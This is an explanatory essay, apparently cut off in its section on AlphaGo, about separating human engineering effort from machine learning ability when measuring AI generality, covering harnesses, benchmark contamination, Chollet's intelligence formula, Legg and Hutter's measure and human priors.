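# Accounting for human engineering effort when measuring how general an AI system is

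## What human effort can a test score hide?

Developers and outside testers measure artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly by giving them tasks and counting the successes. The score reflects the whole system, and people shaped every part of it. They wrote its instructions and tools, chose its training data and sometimes built in knowledge of the test itself. The origin of a good score is unimportant for many purposes, but it matters when someone treats the score as evidence of generality, the ability to handle tasks for which nobody prepared the system, because preparation can produce the same score without that ability.

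The tension goes back to the early decades of AI. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts two definitions of the field. Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition requires machines to perform tasks that would take intelligence in a human. A definition derived from John McCarthy's work requires them to do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. A chess program satisfies Minsky's definition, but whether it satisfies McCarthy's depends on how its programmers built it.

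### The parts of a tested system

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, like a school maths exam with its marking key. A model is the trained network itself, such as the one that writes a chatbot's replies, without any other software built around it. A prompt is the text someone gives the model, such as "Summarise this letter in two sentences", and prompt engineering is the work of revising that text until performance improves. Fine-tuning is training a model further on chosen examples, as when an insurer trains a purchased model on its own past correspondence. A prior is knowledge that a system has before it starts a task, whether programmed, trained in or inborn. For example, someone learning an unfamiliar card game already knows what suits and turns are.

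The remaining part, the harness, is the software around a model that sets its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, a model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. It has no memory between calls and cannot carry out the actions it proposes. When a model outputs a request for a file, the harness opens the file, adds the contents to the next prompt, calls the model again and eventually ends the loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a harness. Some engineers call this software a scaffold, while others use that word only for the instructions and tool descriptions. Hugging Face notes that the field has not settled on one usage.

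An agent, as the term is now used, is a model and a harness working together, so testing an agent tests both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also describes an "evaluation harness", the infrastructure testers use to hand out tasks, record the steps and grade the results. This harness supplies instructions and tools as well, so the testers' choices affect the score too.

These choices can change a score substantially. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, reports that the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of short, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* draws the general lesson that "evals rarely measure models in isolation". OpenAI had a stake in saying this because the settings it recommends raised its own results,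 but the observation holds for any developer's model.

### When people help, what they aim at and where the help sits

The first thing to establish is when the engineering was done, because an engineer cannot tailor a system to a test that does not yet exist. A routine written in 2015 to detect edges in photographs may help a system solve visual puzzles published in 2026, but its author knew nothing about those puzzles. If the author had written the same routine after reading them, it might have been tailored to them. Developers can also know more or less about a test. They may know only that it exists, know its format, have studied sample tasks, or have seen the exact questions.

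People who check whether a system has seen a question before can easily forget to check whether its developer has. Chollet therefore separates ordinary generalization from developer-aware generalization, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developers had met. In the 1960s, for example, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests for people. Chollet argues that developers who can read such a test can work out the abstract form of its problems and write the solution into code, in which case the developers have solved the problems themselves.

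Testers face a milder version of the same problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a government network with ten members, published guidance for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on different questions from those they report, and it counts failure to do this among the "most common and consequential mistakes". Under this rule the reported questions are new, but they are still of a familiar kind, because whoever made the adjustments has studied dozens of similar ones.

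Human effort can differ in its target as well as its timing. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, describes two kinds of targeting that the foundation wants to keep out of its official scores. Task-specific overfitting means building or training a system with knowledge of particular games and then testing it on those games. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for this type of game in general, by training it on artificial games that resemble those in the benchmark or by writing suitable strategies into the harness.

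A third kind of help is not aimed at any particular test. A harness or prompt can be general-purpose, meaning that it was built without reference to the test and is used unchanged across many kinds of task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a small prompt change that improved an agent across several different environments, with each version of the agent running unchanged in all of them. Prompt engineering is therefore not inherently test-specific. But generality is a matter of degree. Claude Code, for example, began as a tool for programmers, and it is better suited to puzzles that a short program can solve.

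Help also differs in where people put it, which can be code, a prompt, training data, the model's design or the choice of settings. Help with almost any aim can go in almost any of these places. This table gives only some examples.

| Where the help sits | Aimed at one task | Aimed at one domain | Aimed at everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A solver for a single puzzle | A library of operations on coloured grids | A tool that lets the model run programs |
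| Prompt | "The blue door opens last" | Advice on exploring grid games | "Check your answer before you send it" |
| Training data | The puzzle and its answer | Thousands of look-alike puzzles | A broad collection of text and images |
| Model design | An input layer shaped like one game's board | Layers that suit pictures | One design for text, images and sound |
| Settings | A number of attempts picked after seeing the result | A reasoning budget picked on sample puzzles | The provider's defaults |

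Knowing only where human effort entered a system does little to establish how general the system is. Developers barred from hand-writing solvers could still put the answers in the training data, and a ban on long prompts would not stop them from supplying a well-chosen tool.

Human effort is easiest to overlook in the choice of settings, because choosing them doesn't look like building anything. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several settings that change results: how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, how random its output is, which company's servers run it, and how many attempts count. If an agent succeeds on three attempts out of four, attempts are independent, and it must succeed three times in a row, its score is 0.75³, or about 42%, a calculation that Anthropic gives. If one success in three attempts is enough, the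 same agent scores 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Either rule may be right for some purpose, and a person has to choose between them.

### Labour and information

Complaints about human help often confuse labour with information about the test. Labour is the hours that people spent, and information about the test is anything in the system at the start that narrows down the answers.

The information in a hint can be measured in bits. Suppose that a puzzle follows one of 1,024 rules, all equally likely. A hint that halves the list supplies one bit, and a hint that names the rule supplies ten, since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. The calculation doesn't include the time the author spent working on the hint. Chollet bases his formal measure of priors on a related idea. It counts only the information in a system that is relevant to the task, so a model's knowledge of French poetry hardly counts against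 it on a grid puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how little effort it can take to give a model useful information. In the foundation's official runs at launch, the prompt stated that the model was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how its replies would be used, but it contained nothing about any particular game. Someone could add a sentence such as "match the shape in the corner, then walk to the exit" in ten seconds. Because the benchmark deliberately withholds the goal of each game, that sentence would do a large part of the model's work for it.

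A perfect score can come entirely from human effort. To show how little a score on its public games can mean, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 of them by replaying moves that humans had made. The harness is useless on any other game. *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 20 minutes as the intended limit for a human session, so one person who already knew how to win could record the whole set in roughly a working day.

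General tools are the opposite case, because they take a great deal of human work to build but contain almost no information about the test. A very large number of people have worked on the Python programming language over more than three decades, putting in far more hours than the replay harness took. An agent that can run Python code may gain a great deal from it, but the language contains nothing about the rule of a puzzle that someone invents next week.

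Even selecting a general tool can pass on information about the test. *ARC-AGI-3* counts hand-picked tools among the ways to raise a score without improving performance in any other domain. If an engineer tries eight sets of tools on the test and keeps the best, the choice carries at most three bits of information about that test (2³ = 8), even though every tool was built for something else. If only one of the eight sets suits the puzzles, even this little information may raise the score by many points.

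A model can also learn a test's questions when developers have done hardly any work aimed at the test. Benchmark questions circulate on the web, and developers collect the web as training data, so the model is trained on the questions along with everything else. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student sitting an exam after receiving, in some cases, the complete set of questions. This inflates the score, but counting the hours developers spent preparing for the test would not reveal it.

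So a record of hours cannot replace a record of information. Hours are still useful to record, because a firm wants to know before it buys a system whether each new task will take three weeks of an engineer's time, regardless of what that work reveals about the system's generality.

### Three systems with the same score

Suppose three systems each solve 80 of the 100 puzzles in a benchmark. The first is a collection of 80 hand-written solvers, one for each puzzle its engineers were able to solve. The second is a model fine-tuned on 10,000 similar, program-generated puzzles. The third is an off-the-shelf general model with no preparation for these puzzles. The testers then give all three systems 100 puzzles of a new kind.

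| System (invented) | Original puzzles | New kind of puzzle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hand-written solvers | 80% | 0% | −80 points |
| Model trained on 10,000 look-alikes | 80% | 30% | −50 points |
| General model as sold | 80% | 75% | −5 points |

The solvers fail completely because each one encodes the answer to a puzzle that is no longer on the test. Chollet writes that when an engineer solves an intelligence-test item and writes the solution down as a program, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's", and this applies directly to the solvers. The general model's drop is too small to interpret, because with 100 puzzles in each test, chance alone would often produce a gap of five points.

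The fine-tuned model's score is harder to interpret. Its 30% on the new puzzles could mean that training on similar puzzles taught it something that partly carries over. It could equally be what the model would have scored before fine-tuning, in which case the 10,000 examples raised its score by 50 points or more on the old puzzles and not at all on the new ones. Only testing the original model would show which explanation is right. The new puzzles might also be harder. The main evidence against that here is the general model's 75%, but scores from human test-takers would be better evidence.

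Invented labour figures for the example show why any ranking by human effort is unreliable. If each solver took half a day, the whole collection took 40 working days. The program that generated the look-alikes took an afternoon. The general model took hundreds of people several years, but none of that work was directed at these puzzles. By total hours, the general model received by far the most human help, yet it is the one whose score holds up when the test changes. By hours spent on this benchmark, the fine-tuned model received almost as little help as the general one, although its training data covered the old puzzles densely.

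*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner of a 2020 competition on the first ARC benchmark, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-crafted operations. Like the invented solvers, this real system relied on human insight into the domain, but its operations could be recombined to solve puzzles their author had never seen. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA won the contest on the harder second version with 24%, using a fairly small model, artificially generated training puzzles and further training during the test itself. Both scores came from unseen tasks, so neither team had simply stored the answers, but both systems depended heavily on the work of people who knew what sort of puzzle to expect.

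The general model is also not the best choice for everyone. A customer who needs only the original 100 puzzles solved has no reason to prefer it to the hand-written solvers, which would probably be cheaper to run. Chollet himself accepts performance on a specific task as a proper measure of success when that task is the end goal. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly says that how strictly testers should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they are trying to learn. Which kinds of human help should count for or against the machine, and does the answer depend on what the score is for?

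## How can a machine's ability to learn be separated from what its builders put in?

To discount human help, an evaluator has to say what would remain without it. For Chollet, that is the ability to learn. He considers a system more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less practice to become good at something unfamiliar, which he calls skill-acquisition efficiency. His 2019 paper expresses this as a formula that nobody can calculate exactly, but that specifies what an evaluator would have to count.

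### Two ways to buy a score

Chollet argues that developers who know a task in advance can make a system as skilled at it as they like. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the system, or supply enough training data to cover nearly every situation that will come up. Most people accept that the first method shows the programmer's intelligence, but they are more inclined to credit the machine for the second because it learned from examples.

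Improvement with experience may not show that a machine can generalize on its own. Suppose a program has a table of situations from a video game, each stored with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the move. The program learns in a sense, since it plays better as the table fills up. But how well it handles new situations depends entirely on the rule for judging similarity, which a programmer wrote and which never changes. Given unlimited recorded play, the program could master almost any video game and still generalize no better than it did at the start.

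Chollet sees a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, a system that played the team game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people well below champion level took only days to find reliable ways to win. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

The mistake is applying to machines an inference that works for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with many other tasks. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell described chess as involving planning, complex perception and several kinds of learning, as it does for human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without those general abilities, and according to Chollet, neither the machine nor the knowledge gained from building it could be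 applied to anything except similar board games.

The argument applies only to tasks that developers know beforehand. A high score on such a task is weak evidence of learning ability, but it is not evidence that the ability is missing, because an excellent learner would also score well.

### Degrees of novelty

Chollet ranks systems by how far a task can depart from what they already know before they fail.

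| Level of generalization | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty, all covered in advance | A noughts-and-crosses program that searches every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind | A program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide family of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
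| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization within the range of human activities. The levels of generalization describe how unfamiliar a task is, and developer-aware generalization requires the task to be unfamiliar to the system's builders too. Some tests use video-game levels that the system has never played. Chollet objects that the developers have the program that generates these levels, so they can produce as much practice material as they want.

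The paper suggests a stricter test. A developer trains a system on one game, and an arbiter secretly designs several related games with different rules. For example, a system trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends. The system's score is the amount of practice it needs to reach a set standard on each new game, adjusted for how much the new game differs from the old one. Every system has to reach the same standard, so final skill doesn't affect the score.

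### The formula, term by term

The formula distinguishes an intelligent system from the skill program it produces by training on a task. The program then performs the task with no further help from the system. Skill is a property of the program, and intelligence is a property of the system that produced it. For a game-playing neural network, the intelligent system is the network together with its training procedure, and the skill program is the finished network that plays one game.

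The evaluator chooses a scope, the set of tasks used to measure intelligence, and assigns each task a value. Each task also needs a skill threshold, the level of performance that counts as solving it. A curriculum is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training. The formula weights each possible curriculum by its probability, and curricula that never bring the system to the threshold add nothing to its score.

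The other terms measure information, and for these Chollet uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. H(a) is the complexity of a, and H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b as input. If b contains most of a, then H(a | b) is small.

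Let S be the shortest program that reaches the skill threshold, and let I be the system as it stands before training. The system's priors are the share of S that the initial system already supplies:

P = [H(S) − H(S | I)] / H(S)

If S takes 1,000 bits to write from nothing and 500 bits to write with the initial system at hand, P is 0.5.

Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. At every step, the evaluator asks how much the latest data would shorten the description of S for a perfect learner that already had all the information in the system at that moment. E is the sum of these reductions, again divided by H(S). Repeating data that the system has already absorbed therefore adds nothing to E. If one system absorbs what it needs in ten steps and another needs a hundred steps of the same curriculum, only ten steps add to the first system's E, while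 all hundred add to the second's.

The last term is generalization difficulty. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Then

G = H(S | T, I) / H(S)

is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both T and the initial system. (The paper's wording describes G as the share that these two "explain", but the formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and the surrounding discussion agrees with the formula.)

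Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. In the training data, the point at −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on a test point at −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the answer right. The shortest rule left out information from the training data that was useful for the test, and G measures how much of this kind of gap a task contains.

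Put together, the definition reads:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × threshold × Σ (probability of curriculum × G / (P + E))]

### A worked case

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, learn the same game, in which the only feedback is a win or a loss. Both reach the threshold. To keep the arithmetic simple, the task's value and threshold both equal 1, each system has only one possible curriculum, and the difficulty is the same for both.

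| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest solution | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Supplied by the initial system | 500 bits (P = 0.5) | 100 bits (P = 0.1) |
| Relevant new information from training | 100 bits (E = 0.1) | 300 bits (E = 0.3) |
| Left unexplained | 300 bits (G = 0.3) | 300 bits (G = 0.3) |
| G / (P + E) | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |

B scores one and a half times as high as A, although it took in three times as much information during training. A needed less training because its builders had already given it half the solution, so an observer who looked only at training data would have called A the faster learner.

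Priors also lower the score by limiting G. G measures the missing part of the solution, which cannot include anything the initial system supplies, so G cannot exceed 1 − P. If A's builders had put in 900 of the 1,000 bits, G could be at most 0.1 and the ratio at most 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. If they had built in the complete solution, P would be 1, and G and the score would both be zero. The 80 hand-written puzzle solvers described earlier would therefore score zero on the puzzles their engineers had solved.

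In practice, two systems with different starting points would rarely face exactly the same difficulty, because G depends on the initial system. The ratio also has no natural maximum, so 0.75 means little on its own. Chollet recommends comparing systems only when they can learn the same tasks, reach the same threshold and start with similar priors.

### Does the harness belong to the system?

The formula's result depends on what the evaluator includes in the initial system, I. Chollet includes the procedure that produces skill programs, the procedure that updates the system after feedback, and whatever the system has stored. A harness fits this description well, since its instructions, tools and memory rules help determine what the model produces. On this reading, a hint in the harness is part of P.

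An evaluator could instead draw the boundary around the model alone. The hint would then count towards E, because the model receives it as a message. The formula adds P and E, so the hint lowers the score wherever the boundary lies, though not by exactly the same amount, since P also limits G. The builders' help goes uncounted only if the evaluator leaves the harness out of the system and ignores the messages it sends to the model.

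Human intervention between runs is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer watches the system fail, works out why, edits the harness and starts again. The system has no record of the failed run, but the edited harness contains what the engineer learned from it. Chollet notes that developer-aware generalization is the same as ordinary generalization if the developer counts as part of the system. By that logic, E should include everything relevant that the engineer saw.

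The formula has no term for working hours or computing power. A system that tries a billion candidate programs against its training examples gains no priors or experience from doing so, so brute-force search does not lower its score.

Chollet acknowledges this and lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that someone could add, and these may matter a great deal. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, compares cost with performance and finds that systems of similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The survey treats this as support for Chollet's framework. The finding does support the general point that accuracy alone leaves out a lot, but it concerns cost, and the formula only covers efficiency with respect to priors and experience.

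The formula also doesn't match the paper's own account of human priors. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world from assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that causes precede effects. He says an evaluator should control only for knowledge, because good assumptions about how to learn are part of intelligence. But P is calculated from the whole initial system, including its learning procedures. If a better learning procedure shortens the description of the solution, P goes up and the system loses credit for an ability the measure should reward. Chollet concedes in a footnote that the boundary between the two kinds of prior is fluid.

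### Why nobody can calculate it

No general procedure can compute algorithmic complexity. Anyone who finds a 600-bit program for a string knows that the string's complexity is at most 600 bits, but cannot in general rule out a shorter program. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue with a former student about Chollet's paper, adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true value. The problem is worse for a quantity like P, the difference between two complexities, because upper limits on two complexities do not limit the difference between them.

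Gurevich also objects that Chollet's measure depends on the language in which programs are written, since a program's length varies with the language. Mathematicians usually dismiss this dependence because switching languages changes every complexity by no more than a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long strings. But Chollet's terms are ratios, and a fixed amount can greatly change a ratio. Gurevich takes a task whose difficulty is 1/100 in one language. In a second language, where every complexity is a million bits greater, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, so a task that seemed to require almost no generalization now seems to require almost nothing but generalization. The second language could be one in which every program must begin with the same million-bit header.

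The student in the dialogue suggests that evaluators could agree on one language with as little built-in information as possible, and Gurevich accepts this in principle. That would stop anyone from choosing a language to get a particular result, but the numbers would still depend on the language chosen. Gurevich concludes that the information theory inspired the approach but is not really its foundation. This seems right, and Chollet's practical advice is consistent with it. He says that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommends keeping priors similar, restricting experience and using tasks that developers have not seen, none of which requires calculating complexity.

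Some researchers build tasks whose difficulty they can control directly. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses artificial worlds governed by combinations of rules, and sets the difficulty by choosing how many and which rules to hold back. The paper places its first three levels within local generalization and describes the next as a small step towards broad generalization. The researchers can measure difficulty in these worlds because they wrote all the rules, an advantage nobody has with ordinary human tasks.

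### A definition with no term for priors

The best-known alternative ignores where an ability came from. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they take the range to be as wide as mathematics allows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or world that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which is at most 1. K is algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. The sum runs over every environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments count the most.

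This measure gives narrowly engineered systems a low score without accounting for priors. Deep Blue plays chess very well, but chess is only one environment, which has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that a crude agent that only records which actions tend to bring rewards would outrank Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

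Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's disagree about a system whose builders prepared it for everything. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would be highly intelligent by their measure if it covered enough environments. "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient", they write. In Chollet's terms, the table would have priors close to 1 and a score close to zero.

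If a table did cover every environment, its owner would have little reason to care how it came about, but no test could confirm that coverage. Legg and Hutter recognise that a practical test can only sample a finite number of environments, and they warn that a test which runs through them in a fixed order would have to reset the agent, in case it learned the order. They compare this to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of checks, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. In the same way, developers who know what is in a fixed benchmark can build a system for it. So a definition without priors works as a definition, but anyone who turns it into a test has to consider again what the builders put in. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on making the measure usable in *An Approximation of the Universal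 Intelligence Measure*, and noted that constructing a practical test from it is not straightforward.

### Whose tasks count?

Chollet rejects measuring intelligence across all possible environments and limits the scope to tasks that matter to people. The choice of scope can change which system scores higher. Suppose that A and B from the worked case also attempt a second task, on which A's ratio is 0.9 and B's is 0.3. With both tasks in scope and weighted equally, A averages 0.7 and B about 0.53, so A now comes out ahead even though neither system has changed.

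Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to calling the human range "general". They argue that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, yet a program that is not especially hard to write can beat him on a modern computer. Chollet had already conceded that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. He notes that people asked to find the longest route through a set of points do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. The dispute is therefore largely about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to what Chollet wants to measure.

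*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a more damaging criticism that the skill-acquisition approach is tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle that its benchmark may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had yet established whether success on the ARC puzzles predicts success at anything else. Until someone does, a system that learns grid puzzles efficiently can't be assumed to learn other tasks efficiently.

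Intelligence can also be defined so that it does not require learning. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model with fixed parameters and no randomness that answers every question in some field correctly. The paper argues that this model cannot learn but is intelligent within that field, and that the speed at which a system acquires skill is a separate dimension. However, this definition cannot distinguish a model that worked out its answers from one whose developers supplied them, and an evaluator of generality needs that distinction. The example is also not clear-cut, because a model with fixed parameters can still use worked examples in its prompt to solve an unfamiliar problem, and Chollet's framework would treat the changing contents of the prompt as part of the system's state.

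### People come prepared too

If evaluators lower a machine's score for the priors its engineers supplied, then in fairness they should apparently also lower a person's score for what evolution and culture supplied. Evolution gave people expectations about the world, and culture gave them language, arithmetic and long experience of games and puzzles. An evaluator who makes the deduction only for machines will conclude that people learn more efficiently, whether or not they do.

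Chollet agrees that people have substantial priors and regards them as the source of human learning ability. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore do better on some problems only by making assumptions that suit them, and people are born with assumptions that suit the world they live in.

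Part of Chollet's reply is that evolution did not prepare people for the test, because it shaped the human mind long before anyone played chess or solved linear equations. People today can handle situations that none of their ancestors met, so they show developer-aware generalization even if evolution is treated as their developer. Evolution also passes on little information, and does so slowly. It can encode in genes only what affects survival and stays constant over very long periods, so Chollet expects innate human knowledge to be fairly small and to overlap heavily with that of other primates.

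The other part is a rule for designing tests. A fair test should require only knowledge that people are born with, state what that knowledge is, and hold machines to the same list. A machine with more built-in knowledge should not take the test, and one with less will be at a disadvantage. Chollet fills in the list from core knowledge theory, a theory in developmental psychology:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect one another by contact.
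- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

The ARC puzzles accordingly avoid words, pictures of real things and even arrows, since people have to learn what an arrow means.

The evidence for core knowledge comes largely from experiments that measure how long infants look at a scene. In the method described in *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, researchers show an infant one scene until the infant loses interest, then show a second that differs in a specific way. An infant who looks for longer again has probably noticed the difference. Researchers can therefore test whether infants react when, say, one solid object seems to pass into another. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult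 brain* summarises such work and reports that infants expect objects to be solid and permanent, and expect agents to pursue their goals consistently and efficiently.

The list of core knowledge systems is not settled. In 2007 the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, the theory's main proponent, and Katherine Kinzler described four systems and a possible fifth, for thinking about social partners. Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023) argues for six. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that the theory assumes core knowledge is innate and so never explains how it develops. If they are right, some of what Chollet classes as priors is experience from the first months of life. A comparison can still be fair, because the rule only requires every test-taker to have the knowledge, wherever it came from.

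A bigger weakness is that the reply addresses only half of the fairness problem. Evolution did not prepare people for the ARC puzzles, but Chollet selected the puzzles to suit people. A machine with equally powerful but different assumptions about the world might do badly on them and very well on puzzles that no human could solve. Chollet accepts this and describes the goal as a specifically human-like form of intelligence. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a very unhuman system learns slowly in general.

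### What happens to people without their priors?

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge by making some of it unusable. They built a simple browser game in which a figure has to collect a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. In some versions, they removed familiar visual cues but kept the layout, rewards and shortest route the same. Other versions altered the controls or the physics.

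A separate group of 120 people played each version, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The instructions told players to finish as fast as possible with the arrow keys, but did not mention the key, the door or any other goal. Players had up to 30 minutes and earned a dollar if they finished.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
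|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above for empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain-block objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
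| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

With every visual cue about objects gone, people took 20 minutes on average, about eleven times as long as in the original game, and their movements became almost random. So many players gave up that the researchers raised the payment to $2.25, and the average probably understates the difficulty. The most useful piece of knowledge, and one of the most general, was that things that stand out from the background are worth investigating. Knowing what a particular object was for helped too, but less. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when both were plain blocks only 42 of 120 players did.

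Dubey and colleagues checked whether the altered games were simply harder to look at by giving simplified versions to a learning program that started with no knowledge of the world. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the look of walkable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, but it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues think this happened because the program's neural network was designed on the assumption that similar-looking patches of an image mean similar things. If so, a human designer had given the supposedly blank learner a prior. The check is limited because the program could not manage the full-sized game and the averages cover only the five runs per version that succeeded.

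The study weakens simple comparisons of human and machine learning speed. The researchers used a simpler game for this check, in which 40 people needed about 3,000 key presses and the learning program needed about 4 million. When new graphics removed the meaning of what was on screen, another 40 people needed about 6,500, while the program's figure hardly changed. Some of the gap between people and the program was therefore due to what people already knew. The very large gap that remained does not measure human learning ability alone, because the players still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and knew that games have goals.

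Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that reaching her was the goal, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Is pretraining an upbringing?

Unlike Dubey and colleagues' learning program, a language model goes through pretraining before it takes any test, which means its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing. One could defend this as comparable to a human upbringing, since people take tests after twenty years of talk, school and play, and may use what they learned.

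In Chollet's formula, what a language model absorbed from text in pretraining counts as priors if the evaluator starts counting from the finished model, and as experience if the evaluator starts from the untrained network. Either way, the relevant information lowers the score. It would be unfair to start from the untrained network for the machine but from adulthood for the person.

Comparing pretraining to upbringing is reasonable up to a point. Both mostly provide general preparation with no particular test in mind, and both pass on what other people have worked out. Chollet observes that children spend much of their time learning things of no immediate use, and that a ten-year-old who had learned only how to get the most sweets would be poorly prepared for later life. A model pretrained on a broad range of text similarly retains much that no specific task requires.

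But pretraining can also expose a model to a benchmark's own questions and to long discussions of how to approach them. Such coaching would also spoil a person's result, because intelligence tests are meant for people who haven't practised for them. Developers also choose the training data, often knowing which tests the model will face, so some of the training is more directed than an ordinary childhood.

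Chollet's definition of priors suggests how to handle the mixture, because it counts only knowledge relevant to the task. On a grid puzzle, one detailed forum thread about such puzzles might matter more than millions of novels. How much to discount a score for pretraining therefore depends on the test. No one can calculate the right amount, but the video-game experiment offers a rough substitute. Testers could change a benchmark's appearance while keeping its structure and see how far a model's score falls. They would need to try several such changes, because a drop after any one of them could mean either that the model relies on the general idea of an object or that it relies on having seen this particular benchmark.

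## How much human knowledge was built into AlphaGo and its successors?

Nobody can calculate exactly how much of a system's skill its builders supplied, but the builders can do an ablation, which means removing one thing they supplied and testing the system again. Some of the best-documented examples come from game-playing programs. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published four of these systems between 2016 and 2019, removing more human knowledge of the games each time.

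### Deep Blue's chess knowledge

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching enormous numbers of possible continuations and scoring the positions it reached. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built the machine, attribute its success partly to the complex evaluation function that produced these scores and partly to a database of grandmaster games.

The evaluation function had more than 8,000 features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how such a function works in a typical chess program. Each feature, such as a trapped piece or an exposed king, has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. If an extra knight adds 3 points and an exposed king subtracts 0.5, a position with both scores 2.5. People choose the features and tune many of the weights by hand.

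Deep Blue also had an opening book, a list of prepared moves that it played without searching. When a position was not in the book, Deep Blue used a larger collection of grandmaster games to give a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen.

### AlphaGo: human games and hand-made inputs

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory. They capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that nobody had found successful rules of thumb for Go like those in chess programs, so programs had to learn the game from data.

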